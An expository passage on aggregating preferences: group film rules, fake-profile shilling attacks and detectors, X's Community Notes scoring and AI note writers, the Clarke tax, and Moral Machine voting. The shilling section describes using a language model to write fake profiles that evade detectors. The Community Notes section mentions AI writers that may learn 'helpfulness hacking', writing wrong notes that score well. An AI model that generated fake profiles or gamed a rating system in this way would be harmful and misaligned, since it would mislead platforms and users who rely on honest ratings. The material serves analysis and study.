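When several people want to watch a film together, the system has to combine their preferences. Suppose three friends rate film X 5, 5 and 1, and film Y 3, 4 and 3. The table applies four common rules that Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025) describe in *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*.

| Rule | Score of X | Score of Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average (or sum) | 3.67 | 3.33 | X |
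| Least misery: highest minimum rating | 1 | 3 | Y |
| Most pleasure: highest single rating | 5 | 4 | X |
| Approval: most ratings above 3 | 2 | 1 | X |

Under the average, two enthusiastic friends can outweigh a third who would dislike the film. Least misery protects the third friend, but it can give extreme results in a larger group. A film that nine people rate 5 and one rates 1 would lose to a film that all ten rate 2. The result under approval depends on the threshold. If ratings above 2 count as approval, Y wins by three approvals to two. The rules disagree even when the ratings are perfectly accurate, so more accurate predictions would not settle which rule to use.

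People can now ask a language model to choose for a group. Waterschoot and colleagues tested whether four small models could follow stated rules, using 1,000 invented groups with two to eight members and five to 50 options. Accuracy began to fall when there were more than 100 ratings. An ordinary program can apply the same rules to any number of ratings without losing accuracy.

Larger models handle small groups well. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus on decisions with two users and five options. The three models applied the sum and least-misery rules correctly in all 1,500 trials. Du mainly wanted to know what they would do when nobody told them which rule to use.

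The main test had 1,200 cases in which the two rules disagreed, half with artificial ratings and half with real film ratings. When the prompt did not say who should choose the rule, the models recommended a single option straight away in 93 to 98 per cent of responses. When the user told them not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, they recommended a single option only once in 3,600 responses. Instead, they almost always explained which options different approaches would favour and asked the user to choose. They still recommended an option in 83 to 100 per cent of cases where both people had the same favourite, so the instruction did not make them generally reluctant to answer.

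The models also differed in what they recommended. With artificial ratings and no instruction about the rule, GPT's recommendation matched the highest sum 95.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59.2 per cent for Qwen and 43.9 per cent for Claude. With real film ratings, GPT's figure fell to 55.6 per cent. Repeating an identical prompt changed the choice in 8 to 20 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Two friends who ask a chatbot for a film may therefore get a recommendation based on a rule neither of them chose, and may get a different one if they ask again.

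A model's explanation may not reveal the rule it used. In *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* (2025), Waterschoot and colleagues found that three of four models' recommendations were similar to the sum rule's, while Gemma3's were closest to those of the most pleasure rule. Du notes that the models' explanations did not clearly match their recommendations. Having the model present the alternatives before it chooses looks more promising, although Du tested this only with pairs of users who gave numerical ratings.

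### Fake rating profiles

In a shilling attack, someone creates fake users to promote or demote an item. Suppose a fake user, Dan, gives films 1 to 3 the same ratings as Ana, film 4 a 1 and film 5 a 5. Dan's weight is 1, the highest possible, and film 5 now beats film 4 by 4.25 to 2.63. A system that followed only the nearest neighbour would copy Dan's ratings.

Attackers rarely know individual users' ratings, so one older method creates fake profiles that give high ratings to popular items many real users like. These profiles often look alike, which helps detectors find them. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, tested whether a language model could produce more convincing ones. They used GPT-4o-mini to simulate customers who rated and reviewed Amazon books, car products and pet supplies. They added one fake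 customer for every 20 real ones to promote ten randomly chosen products.

In one system that used only ratings, the attack raised the predicted ratings of the promoted books by 0.74 points on average, compared with 0.65 for the strongest older attack. In another, the figures were 0.91 and 0.88. Some older attacks did better on pet supplies, so the gain in strength was modest. However, the language model's profiles were harder to detect, and both detectors that Gu and colleagues tried performed worst on them. Most existing detectors focus on ratings, so checking the wording of the reviews might still help identify such profiles.

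The 5 per cent share amounted to about 170 fake accounts among 3,441 book customers, but an attacker would need 500,000 for the same share at a shop with ten million customers. The attack had more effect on the least active fifth of real users, presumably because the system had little data on their tastes.

Li and colleagues used language models to defend against fake users. Their method first selects users whose behaviour looks suspicious, such as those unusually similar to another user. A language model then reads the titles and descriptions of the items in each suspect's history and judges whether a real person would plausibly have chosen them. They trained a small model, SemanticShield, for this task and tested it on films, news and clothing, with one fake user for every 100 real ones. The table shows the share of fake users found, then the share of real users wrongly flagged, both averaged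 over six attacks.

| Detector | Films | News | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS, an older method | 95.0% / 1.59% | 86.4% / 1.67% | 76.9% / 1.77% |
| Llama-3-70B, without special training | 92.7% / 0.72% | 86.1% / 0.97% | 91.6% / 2.29% |
| SemanticShield | 100% / 0.07% | 99.4% / 0.24% | 99.7% / 0.51% |

When fake users are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can flag many real people. Among 10,000 real clothing customers and 100 fake ones, SemanticShield would find nearly all the fakes but also flag about 51 real people, a third of everyone it flagged. CBS would find 77 fakes and flag 177 real people. A shop that deleted every flagged account would lose the ratings of many real customers.

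SemanticShield had been trained on examples of the same six attacks, but it also found at least 96.7 per cent of the fake users from two attacks it had not seen before. None of the eight attacks used a language model to write the profiles. The high detection rates may not carry over to profiles written by one, because SemanticShield looks for histories that don't make sense, while the language model in the attack by Gu and colleagues picks products to suit an invented person's tastes.

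### Clicks as votes

Ana knows that she has rated a film, but recommender systems also learn from what people do without meaning to rate anything. The encyclopedia article *Recommender system* lists what a user views, how long they spend on it and what they buy among these implicit signals. Pennock and colleagues described a browser add-on that recommended links based partly on other people's surfing habits. They also noted that several researchers already called ratings "votes".

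A click that changes what strangers see also works like a vote. But the person clicking usually doesn't know the rule for counting it, and may not know that they are voting. They can't easily abstain or correct a misleading ballot, such as watching a video to the end because it annoyed them. The company can also change the rule without telling anyone. Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues' *Introduction to Computational Social Choice* describes group recommendation as an ideal testing ground because the stakes are low and designers can freely switch between rules. This is reasonable for a group choosing a film, but less so for a system that decides which news millions of people see.

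The main reply is that a usable alternative would need these signals too. People rate very few of the things they use. In the Amazon book data, 99.66 per cent of possible customer-book pairs had no entry, even after Gu and colleagues removed customers and books with fewer than five entries. Koren and Bell show in *Advances in Collaborative Filtering* that implicit feedback can make predictions more accurate. A system that counted only deliberate ratings would have little information about most users, and people who enjoy rating things would have most of the influence.

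This is a good reason to count clicks, but not to hide this from users. A service could tell users which actions affect other people's recommendations and let them exclude individual items from their history. Publishing the exact weights is harder to justify, since it would also show the owners of fake accounts which actions to imitate.

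## Community Notes, where an algorithm decides which notes are shown

The exact weights of most recommender systems are private, but X, formerly Twitter, publishes the code and data behind the vote in its Community Notes programme. Volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, other volunteers rate the notes, and an algorithm uses the ratings to decide which notes everyone can see. The programme began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Meta has since replaced third-party fact-checking in the United States with a similar system, and its *Community Notes* page describes early tests in 16 Latin American countries.

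### From a note to a public correction

According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026), people can join only if they have been active on X for at least six months and have a verified phone number and a clean record under the site's rules. A contributor who considers a post misleading can write a note. Others rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. The algorithm then labels the note "helpful", "not helpful" or "needs more ratings". Only notes labeled helpful appear under the post for all users, and a label can change as more ratings arrive.

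Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that in June 2026 a note generally needed at least ten ratings to be classed as helpful and five to be classed as not helpful.

An early version of the algorithm required 84 per cent of a note's ratings to be "helpful". A rule like that favours whichever political side has more raters. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes its replacement, a form of bridging-based ranking, which rewards content that people on both sides of a divide approve of.

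### The scoring formula

The replacement uses matrix factorisation, the method that recommender systems use to fill in missing ratings. It predicts the rating that user u will give to note n as

r(u, n) = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

Here μ is the overall mean, which reflects how readily contributors rate notes helpful. The rater intercept, i(u), is higher for generous raters. The rater factor, f(u), and the note factor, f(n), represent viewpoints, and their product is positive when the two match. The note intercept, i(n), is the approval that remains after the model accounts for the other terms.

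The algorithm learns the factors from past ratings, without labels showing which side each rater is on. In practice, negative rater factors correspond to left-leaning rating patterns and positive ones to right-leaning patterns (Li and Bakker, 2026, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*). Community Notes uses only the note intercept, so each note has the same score for everyone, whereas a film service would use the whole prediction to give each user a personal list.

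The algorithm fits these values to the ratings as a recommender system does, with a penalty of 0.15 times each squared intercept and 0.03 times each squared factor. Because the penalty on intercepts is five times as high, the model attributes approval to shared viewpoint where possible.

Suppose the overall mean is 0.3, all rater intercepts are zero, and left-leaning and right-leaning raters have factors of −1 and +1. The real algorithm estimates these numbers together with the note's factor and intercept, but fixing them makes the arithmetic easier. If eight left-leaning raters all find a note helpful and nobody else rates it, the model has to fit ratings that are 0.7 above the mean. It does this with the lowest penalty by giving the note a factor of −0.58 and an intercept of only 0.12. If the eight approving raters are split four and four, a nonzero factor doesn't improve the fit, because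 it would raise the prediction for one side and lower it for the other. The intercept then rises to 0.69.

In the published 2022 model, a note becomes helpful with an intercept of at least 0.40 and not helpful at −0.08 or below. Under the same assumptions, two notes with ten ratings each get these scores:

| Note | Left-leaning raters who approve | Right-leaning raters who approve | Total approval | Intercept |
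|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 8 of 10 | 0.20 |
| B | 5 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 7 of 10 | 0.50 |

Note A has more approval, but only note B appears. A note's intercept is roughly the average of the two sides' approval rates minus the overall mean, however many raters each side has.

This gives raters on the smaller side more influence. If one of the two right-leaning raters changes their rating of note B to not helpful, the note's intercept drops to 0.26 and the note is no longer shown. If one of the five approving left-leaning raters does the same, the intercept drops only to 0.44 and the note stays. The rule therefore breaks May's requirement to treat all voters alike. That is defensible if the aim is to find notes that both sides will accept, but those notes may not be accurate. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the method needs at least a few people on each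 side who can agree.

The 2022 algorithm also ran the calculation twice. Between runs, it removed raters whose early ratings matched the provisional labels less than 66 per cent of the time, and contributors who had written too many poor notes. These filters removed about half of all raters and ratings. They keep out careless and hostile raters, but can exclude honest people who often disagree with the consensus. X has continued to revise the scoring. According to a public comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, X announced a pilot of a new scoring method in November 2025 after critics complained that notes appeared too slowly.

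### Effects on belief and sharing

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the algorithm in surveys that showed users misleading posts with or without notes. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the new algorithm were 41 per cent less likely to agree with the post than people who saw no note, compared with 22 per cent for notes chosen by the 84 per cent rule. The team used this survey to choose between algorithms, so the new algorithm's result may have been partly luck. In a second survey in April 2022, with 46 notes, the new algorithm's effect was 26 per cent, which is probably the better estimate. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

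Twitter also ran a randomised experiment on the live site, showing notes to some users and not to others. Users who saw a note were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or retweet the post. Later studies outside the company also suggest that notes reduce engagement. Miller and colleagues cite one in which reposts dropped by 46 per cent after a note appeared.

But a note can only prevent future sharing. *The trust consensus paradox*, a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note. If a post would get 1,000 reposts without a note and 800 of them come before the note appears, cutting the rest by 46 per cent prevents only 92. A 2026 study of 237,180 posts and their reposts, quoted in Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026), concluded that notes work once attached but often arrive after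 the stage when posts spread fastest. Musk has since announced that X will message users who interacted with a post that later receives a correction.

Most notes are never shown. Miller and colleagues found that in June 2026, 10.4 per cent of human-written notes were rated helpful and 9.0 per cent not helpful, leaving about four in five undecided. These figures exclude undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so the full undecided share was even higher. Some undecided notes were presumably poor or unnecessary, but ISD found that accurate, well-sourced notes about politically charged events often went unpublished. The bridging rule makes this likely, since a correction that embarrasses one side may get few helpful ratings from that side.

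### Coordinated raters

The same feature makes notes easier to block than to publish. In the example, changing one rating on the smaller side hid note B. Publishing a false note requires approval from both sides, so fake accounts would first have to build rating histories that place them on each side. The filter for unreliable raters adds another obstacle. Wojcik and colleagues expected these features to give some protection but left a proper analysis of manipulation to later work.

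Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes how a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to give a "not helpful" rating to a note that refuted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note had been labelled helpful within about three hours of being proposed, but lost that label about a day later. The timing suggests that the campaign worked, although other raters may have contributed. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre, found at least twenty other cases in which this channel or another urged subscribers to rate notes.

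Public data helps outsiders find such campaigns, but it could also help attackers, so X publishes ratings after a 48-hour delay. Wojcik and colleagues judged raters only on early ratings, partly because someone could otherwise gain a good record by copying published results.

### AI note writers

On 1 July 2025, X announced that developers could build AI systems to write notes. PC Gamer's *X's latest terrible idea allows AI chatbots to propose Community Notes* (2025) quotes the slogan, "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge". The first AI writer joined on 2 September. An AI writer must pass automatic checks on its 50 most recent notes before people start rating them. For example, at least 95 per cent of the notes must have working links, and another model predicts whether they address the post's claims without adding opinion.

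After that, X limits how many notes a writer can submit each day, based on a score for their earlier notes. The score is the number of helpful notes minus the number of not helpful ones, divided by the total number of notes. A writer with a score of 10 per cent can submit up to 50 notes a day, and one with 20 per cent can submit up to 500.

A later analysis by the Tow Center, reported in the Columbia Journalism Review, found that eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10 per cent of the notes shown to the public each day. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 27 enrolled AI accounts, 24 of them active, in data up to March 2026. By June, X's own system, the Community Writer, produced 41 per cent of proposed notes and 52 per cent of those rated helpful. Its notes received only 22 per cent of contributors' ratings, partly because it deletes notes whose early ratings are poor.

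Miller and colleagues describe AI writing as an addition to human work. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the daily number of helpful notes rose by 86 per cent. If the Community Writer's share in September 2026 was the same as in June, all other writers together produced about 11 per cent fewer helpful notes than before AI writers arrived (0.48 × 1.86 = 0.89). Most of the AI notes would then have added to the total, but some would have replaced human ones.

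Acceptance rates are hard to compare because AI and human writers choose different posts and submit notes at different times. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Of the AI notes, 13.1 per cent reached helpful status, against 18.0 per cent of the human ones. X released posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so the AI notes often came later. They received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, and the penalty on intercepts keeps the scores of notes with few ratings low.

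To make the comparison fairer, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only raters who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored 0.21 on average and the human notes 0.18. About 2.4 per cent of the AI notes and 1.9 per cent of the human notes would have earned helpful status, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Individual ratings also favoured AI notes. In a version of the analysis that grouped raters by viewpoint, AI notes had an advantage of about 0.10 on the scale from 0 to 1 among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. Because a note needs support from both sides, the small advantage among right-leaning raters limits how much the larger advantage among the other groups can help.

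Timing may matter less now. X now gives successful AI writers access to larger feeds, which include posts that a single user has questioned. When the Community Writer and someone else both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer was first 60 per cent of the time, excluding notes it later deleted.

### Keeping the ratings human

AI systems may write notes but not rate them. X's interface for AI writers lets them request posts, evaluate drafts, submit and delete notes, and read the results, but has no function for submitting ratings. Before the launch, Li, De and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked on Community Notes, had proposed this division of labour in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. They argue that people trust the programme because of who evaluates the notes, regardless of who drafts them.

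There is also a practical reason to leave rating to humans. If language models rated notes too, a writer could test drafts on similar models until a draft passed, and a mistake shared by the writing and rating models could get through both stages. Human raters at least offer a separate check, but a ban on AI ratings can't stop a contributor from asking a chatbot how to rate a note. Li and colleagues themselves suggest that AI could assist raters, for example by having one model attack a note and another defend it. That could expose errors, but raters who simply followed the winning model would no longer provide an independent check.

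People make the final decision by rating notes, but they rate only the notes that software has already selected. In June 2026, X's largest feed contained 682,889 posts. The Community Writer's first filter kept 116,649 of them, and its language models drafted notes for 76,787. After further checks, 8,981 posts had a submitted note, and 946 of these had a note that people rated helpful.

### Writing to please the scorer

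Li and colleagues warned that AI writers might learn to write persuasive notes that score well even when they are wrong, which they call "helpfulness hacking". They also proposed training models on predicted ratings from different kinds of users, with the predicted note intercept as the reward. Such training would directly reward a model for scoring well, so they suggested also rewarding new styles and approaches to keep notes from all becoming bland.

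The Community Writer already optimises for approval at several stages. X trained one of its models on what contributors had found helpful. The system produces up to three drafts from each of two models, picks the one with the best predicted ratings, and rejects those that seem unlikely to succeed. After submission, it checks the ratings every minute and can delete a note after only three.

This is harmless as long as raters reward accuracy. An earlier study, cited by Miller and colleagues, found 97 per cent of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but it predates X's admission of AI writers. Raters in the study by Li and Bakker tended to say the AI notes had more neutral language and better sources. The Community Writer also compares screenshots of a post's images or video with the sources a note cites. None of this settles the objection, because ratings can't reveal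 errors that raters missed. A better test would have fact-checkers verify a random sample of published notes without knowing who wrote them.

There is stronger evidence that writers have reason to avoid contested posts, a less dramatic problem. A score of 5 per cent allows only about 15 notes a day, compared with 500 at 20 per cent. A writer that corrects divisive claims accurately but rarely persuades both sides will therefore have little chance to publish. The Community Writer's first filter also selects posts by how likely they are to receive a helpful note. In the largest feed, it dropped about a quarter of the posts on which human-written notes succeeded.

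Renée DiResta, who studies election rumours, reports in Agents of Influence's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that her own AI writer's corrections may not be published even when they are accurate and neutrally worded. X could reduce the incentive to avoid topics where this is likely by reserving part of each writer's quota for posts that many users have asked to have checked, whatever the predicted ratings. This would use more of the raters' time, and some accurate notes would still fail to win support from both sides.

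## Software agents that choose a joint plan

Community Notes relies on human voters, but in a multi-agent system the voters are programs, such as those controlling delivery robots from three companies that share a building. If one company owned all the robots, it could have them accurately report how much effort each plan would require of them, then pick the best plan. With three owners, each can program its robots to exaggerate that effort, so they need a selection rule that works even when every participant acts in its own interest.

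AI researchers had traditionally made software agents negotiate a joint plan. Ephrati and Rosenschein (1991), in *The Clarke Tax as a Consensus Mechanism Among Automated Agents*, argued that negotiation mainly serves to reveal what the agents want, because finding the best plan after that is only a calculation. A vote could also reveal what they want if no agent could gain by lying. But the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that, under most voting rules that use only rankings, an agent can sometimes gain by lying. Ephrati and Rosenschein therefore had the agents state how much each plan was worth to them, and charged those whose stated values changed which plan was chosen.

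### The Clarke tax

The charge is the Clarke tax, which E. H. Clarke proposed in 1971. Each agent puts a value on every plan, and the plan with the highest total wins. An agent pays only if the others would have chosen a different plan without it. Its tax is the amount by which the others preferred that plan:

tax(i) = max Σ v(j, k) − Σ v(j, w)

Here v(j, k) is the value that agent j claims for plan k, and w is the winning plan. Both sums leave out agent i, and the maximum is the highest total that any plan gets from the other agents.

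Suppose three robots choose between two plans and report their true values.

| Robot | Value of plan A | Value of plan B | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Plan A wins by 10 to 9. Without robot 1, plan B would have won by 9 to 0, so robot 1 pays 9 and keeps a net gain of 1. Robots 2 and 3 pay nothing, because A would have won without either of them.

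Robot 1 can't reduce its tax by claiming less, since the formula uses only the other robots' claims. If it claims more than 9, A wins and it pays 9. If it claims less than 9, B wins and it loses its gain of 1. To make B win, Robot 2 would have to claim more than 7 and pay a tax of 10 − 3 = 7 for a plan worth 6 to it. To do the same, Robot 3 would have to claim more than 4 and pay 4 for a plan worth 3 to it. A robot acting alone therefore does best by telling the truth, whatever the others claim.

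The tax also discourages agents from inflating their numbers, because an agent that does so risks being taxed for it. Recommender systems had no such check, so one person could use bigger numbers than another. But the amounts have to be in a unit that all the owners care about equally, such as money or hours of work. If one owner is much richer than the others, that owner's robot can outbid theirs on matters the owner cares little about.

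### Collusion and wasted tax

Reporting true values is the best strategy only for agents acting alone. Suppose robots 2 and 3 agree to claim 20 each for plan B, which then wins by 40 to 10. If either robot were removed, B would still win by 20 to 10. Neither robot changes the result by itself, so neither pays anything. They gain 6 and 3, while robot 1 loses a plan worth 10 to it.

The agreement is also easy to keep. If robot 3 claims 20, robot 2 gets plan B without paying, whether it claims 20 or its true value of 6, so it gains nothing by breaking the agreement. But it has to trust robot 3, because if only robot 2 claims 20, it pays 7 and ends up worse off than if it had claimed 6. Two robots with the same owner wouldn't have this problem. Ephrati and Rosenschein acknowledged that coalitions could manipulate the tax and left the problem to future work.

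Another difficulty is that the tax money has to leave the group to keep the agents honest. If the robots shared the tax equally, each would get 3 of the 9 that robot 1 pays. Robot 2 could then claim 6.9 for plan B instead of 6. A would still win, by 10 to 9.9, but the tax would rise to 9.9 and robot 2's share to 3.3.

The tax can take most of the value of the chosen plan. Plan A is worth a total of 10 to the robots, but the tax leaves them with only 1. They would have had 9 if they had picked plan B without a tax. The waste usually shrinks in larger groups, where a single agent rarely changes the result. If ten robots each valued A at 1 and nine each valued B at 1, A would again win by 10 to 9, but no robot would pay a tax. Removing any one of A's supporters would leave a tie, so no supporter's vote lowers the total value the others receive.

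Ephrati and Rosenschein proposed dividing the agents into separate voting groups and giving each group's tax to agents outside it. Agents whose goals involve the same objects would vote together. They could pay their debts by doing work for others later, which removes the need for a shared currency but requires someone to keep accounts. An agent might keep joining new groups to avoid paying what it owes, another problem Ephrati and Rosenschein left open.

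Before they vote, the robots must also settle how to divide the work. If those that benefit most from a plan had to do most of the work, which seems fair, a robot would have a reason to understate its benefit. Ephrati and Rosenschein found it most convenient to divide the work equally, although a robot then works just as hard for a plan that hardly helps it.

### How agents value a plan

An agent can report its values honestly only if it has a way to work them out. Ephrati and Rosenschein illustrated this with three agents that wanted to arrange the same blocks differently. Their goals were two, three and four moves away, and each agent valued its goal at the number of moves needed to reach it. They voted on six possible arrangements.

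If each agent values only arrangements that fully meet its goal, the most valuable single goal wins. The third agent gets everything it wants and pays a tax of 3. If agents also give partial value to arrangements that meet part of their goals, the same arrangement wins, but the tax falls to 1.5. But partial value can be misleading, because an agent may have to undo the part already in place to achieve the rest.

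The most useful measure is the value of the goal minus the cost of the moves still needed to reach it. With this measure, the agents choose an arrangement that meets none of the three goals but is only one move away from each, and nobody pays a tax. The agents could then toss a coin to decide who makes the last move. All three votes used the same rule and the same goals, so the compromise came entirely from a better way of valuing arrangements that fall short of a goal.

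The result also depends on which arrangements are on the list. Ephrati and Rosenschein had a program build the list from the agents' declared goals, by combining as many of their demands as possible without contradiction. If the program also picked the best arrangement, the agents would not need to vote, but an agent could add false demands to its goal to make its favourite arrangement look best for the whole group, and no tax would discourage this.

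### Voting on one step at a time

A list of complete plans soon becomes too long. With ten steps and four possible joint actions at each step, there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible plans. In *Multi-Agent Planning as a Dynamic Search for Social Consensus* (1993), Ephrati and Rosenschein had the agents vote on the plan step by step instead. The agents choose the next joint action, add it to the plan, and vote again from the situation it would produce. For a ten-step plan, each agent then has to value only 40 options, four in each vote.

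The method also reduces how much the agents have to disclose. *Distributed consensus mechanisms for self-interested heterogeneous agents* lists the need for a central vote counter and the lack of privacy as drawbacks of the original tax. For example, a company may not want its competitors to learn how much it values each possible delivery. In *Deriving consensus in multiagent systems*, Ephrati and Rosenschein (1996) considered how agents could agree without revealing all their preferences or listing the alternatives before the vote.

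Voting step by step works only if the agents can judge an unfinished plan. Suppose that clearing the left aisle first brings an immediate benefit of 5, but the best complete plan that starts this way is worth 6. Clearing the right aisle first brings only 3 immediately but makes a plan worth 10 possible. Robots that consider only the immediate benefit will clear the left aisle and miss the better plan. Subtracting the effort required for the remaining moves, as in the blocks example, helps because it makes each robot look ahead to its goal. But a robot's estimate of that effort may be wrong if it depends on what the other robots choose later.

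### Separate votes on linked issues

Another way to shorten the list is to split a plan into separate yes-or-no questions. Özkal-Sanver and Sanver (2003), in *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting*, note that 17 proposals produce 131,072 possible combinations, far too many for a voter to rank, whereas 17 separate votes are easy to hold. However, the separate answers may not form a coherent plan.

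Suppose three robots share a battery that can power any two of three tasks. If they start all three, the battery runs out and they finish none. Each robot votes for the two tasks it prefers.

| Robot | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every task passes by two votes to one, so the robots end up with the one combination that drains the battery, even though none of them voted for it. In *A Short Introduction to Computational Social Choice*, Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues give a similar case with 100 residents. Forty-nine want a swimming pool but no tennis court, 49 want a tennis court but no pool, and two want both. When the residents vote on each facility separately, both pass by 51 to 49, although only two residents wanted both.

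Separate votes can leave every voter worse off even if the issues are unrelated. Suppose the robots vote on three detours, each of which saves two robots one minute and delays the third by three minutes, with a different robot delayed each time. All three detours pass by two votes to one, so each robot saves two minutes but loses three, and would have been better off if the group had rejected all three detours. Özkal-Sanver and Sanver proved that with three or more proposals, or an even number of voters, no rule that treats voters alike and decides each proposal separately in the same way can guarantee an outcome that the voters wouldn't unanimously swap for another. With two proposals and an odd number of voters, majority rule is the only such rule that can.

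The guarantee fails partly because a yes or no doesn't show how much a voter cares. If every robot cared equally about all three detours, each would rather get its way on two than on one, and the majority result would be a good compromise. The Clarke tax accounts for how much the robots care. It would reject each detour, because a gain of two minutes is less than a loss of three. But each robot would block one detour and have to pay a tax worth two minutes for doing so. Unless the money came back to them in some other way, all three would be worse off than if they had accepted the detours and lost one minute each.

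For linked issues, the usual remedy is to vote in sequence. *A Problem with Referendums* (Lacy and Niou, 2000), which describes a real case of the problem in a vote on the internet, reports that sequential voting prevents a group from choosing an outcome that every voter ranks last. In the battery example, tasks 1 and 2 pass first. All three robots can then see that a third task would drain the battery, so they reject it, and robot 1 gets exactly the pair it wanted. If the group had started with tasks 2 and 3, robot 3 would have got its favourite pair. Whoever sets the order therefore has some of the power that a chairperson has in a majority cycle.

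Voting on whole combinations avoids this, but is impractical for large plans because there are too many combinations. Agents can save space by describing their preferences with general rules, such as "no more than two tasks on one battery", instead of ranking every combination. Chevaleyre and colleagues point out that even plurality and Borda winners become hard to compute from such descriptions, and that under many voting rules, splitting the work into separate votes can change the winner.

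### The Moral Machine vote

A self-driving car has no time to hold a vote before a crash, so Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed learning people's preferences in advance and having a program work out how they would vote. They used data from the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors two possible outcomes of an unavoidable accident and asked which they preferred. For example, a car with failed brakes might either hit a wall and kill its three passengers or swerve and kill a pedestrian crossing on a red light. In the data, 1,303,778 people made 18,254,285 comparisons, about 14 each.

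The system has four steps:

1. People compare pairs of outcomes. Each outcome is a list of features, such as the number of victims and their age, gender, health and species.
2. A program learns a weight for each feature from each person's answers. Adding up the weighted features gives the value of any outcome to that person, including outcomes nobody has shown them.
3. The program averages everyone's weights to get a single model of society's preferences.
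4. When the car faces a dilemma, it uses this model to predict how people would rank the available outcomes, and a voting rule selects one.

The model allows for some randomness in people's answers. The probability that someone prefers outcome x to outcome y is Φ(μ(x) − μ(y)), where μ is the value of an outcome and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have the same value, the probability is 50 per cent, and if the value of x is higher by 1, it is 84 per cent.

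Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of voting rule for the last step doesn't matter in their model. The outcome with the highest average value wins, or ties for first place, under plurality, Borda and every other rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. The car therefore only has to calculate the average value of each outcome and pick the highest.

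The agreement between the rules is convenient, but it comes from the averaging. In the earlier nine-voter example, A had both the most first places and the most last places. A single model with random variation can't produce this pattern, because the option with the highest value is always the least likely to come last. Step 3 therefore removes the kind of division that makes voting rules disagree before step 4 applies a voting rule.

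Averaging is also unfair to minorities, as Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, show. They consider a population with two groups whose members agree among themselves. Each group's weights form an arrow, and the angle between the arrows measures how far the groups disagree. Suppose the minority makes up 30 per cent of the population. Assuming, as Feffer and colleagues do, that dilemmas are spread evenly in all directions, the minority wins this share of the cases in which the groups disagree:

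| Angle between the groups | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 60° | 28% |
| 90° | 26% |
| 150° | 13% |

The minority always gets less than its 30 per cent share, and the shortfall is greatest when the groups disagree most. Real populations are less neatly divided, but Feffer and colleagues argue that the problem persists when opinions vary within each group.

The minority falls short even when everyone votes honestly, but the majority can do even better by lying. Suppose the majority cares only about the number of victims, while the minority cares only about whether the victims were obeying the law. Their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the honest average is (0.7, 0.3). If the majority instead reports (0.90, −0.43), as if it preferred to save people who break the law, the average becomes (0.63, 0). Only the number of victims now counts, and the majority wins every dispute. Such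 lying is less of a worry for the Moral Machine data, because hundreds of thousands of visitors would have had to coordinate their answers, and they compared outcomes instead of reporting weights. It would matter more if a manufacturer announced that the next survey would control real cars.

A more basic objection is that popularity doesn't make a choice right. Noothigattu and colleagues reply that philosophers have argued about ethical principles for centuries without agreeing, so society's opinion may be the best approximation available. They also quote an argument by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues that combining many people's views could cancel out individual moral mistakes. That works for mistakes that differ from person to person, but not for a prejudice that most visitors share. Since the features include gender and health, the system could learn to value some people's lives less than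 others'. Noothigattu and colleagues limit the damage by using the vote only when there is no technical way to avoid the accident and the law doesn't settle the choice. The law would then override a discriminatory vote, but only in places that forbid such discrimination.

As alternatives to averaging, Feffer and colleagues discuss median-based methods and drawing one person at random to decide each case. With a random draw, the minority would get its way in 30 per cent of disputes on average, and, as in any random ballot, people would have no reason to misstate their preferences. But two identical accidents could end differently by chance, which may be harder to defend to the victims' families than an unfair average.

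*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) studies a series of decisions rather than single ones. In its test on the Moral Machine data, a model of each country's preferences served as a voter in 100 rounds, each with 100 options. Spreading influence over many rounds can help groups that would lose every vote if each were decided separately, but it too can make the result of one accident depend on who won earlier rounds. The paper includes a warning that its results don't show such models are ready to automate moral reasoning.

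## Language models that vote with one another

Language models that vote with one another usually vote on questions that have a correct answer, such as sums or medical exam questions, so researchers can check how often the vote is right.

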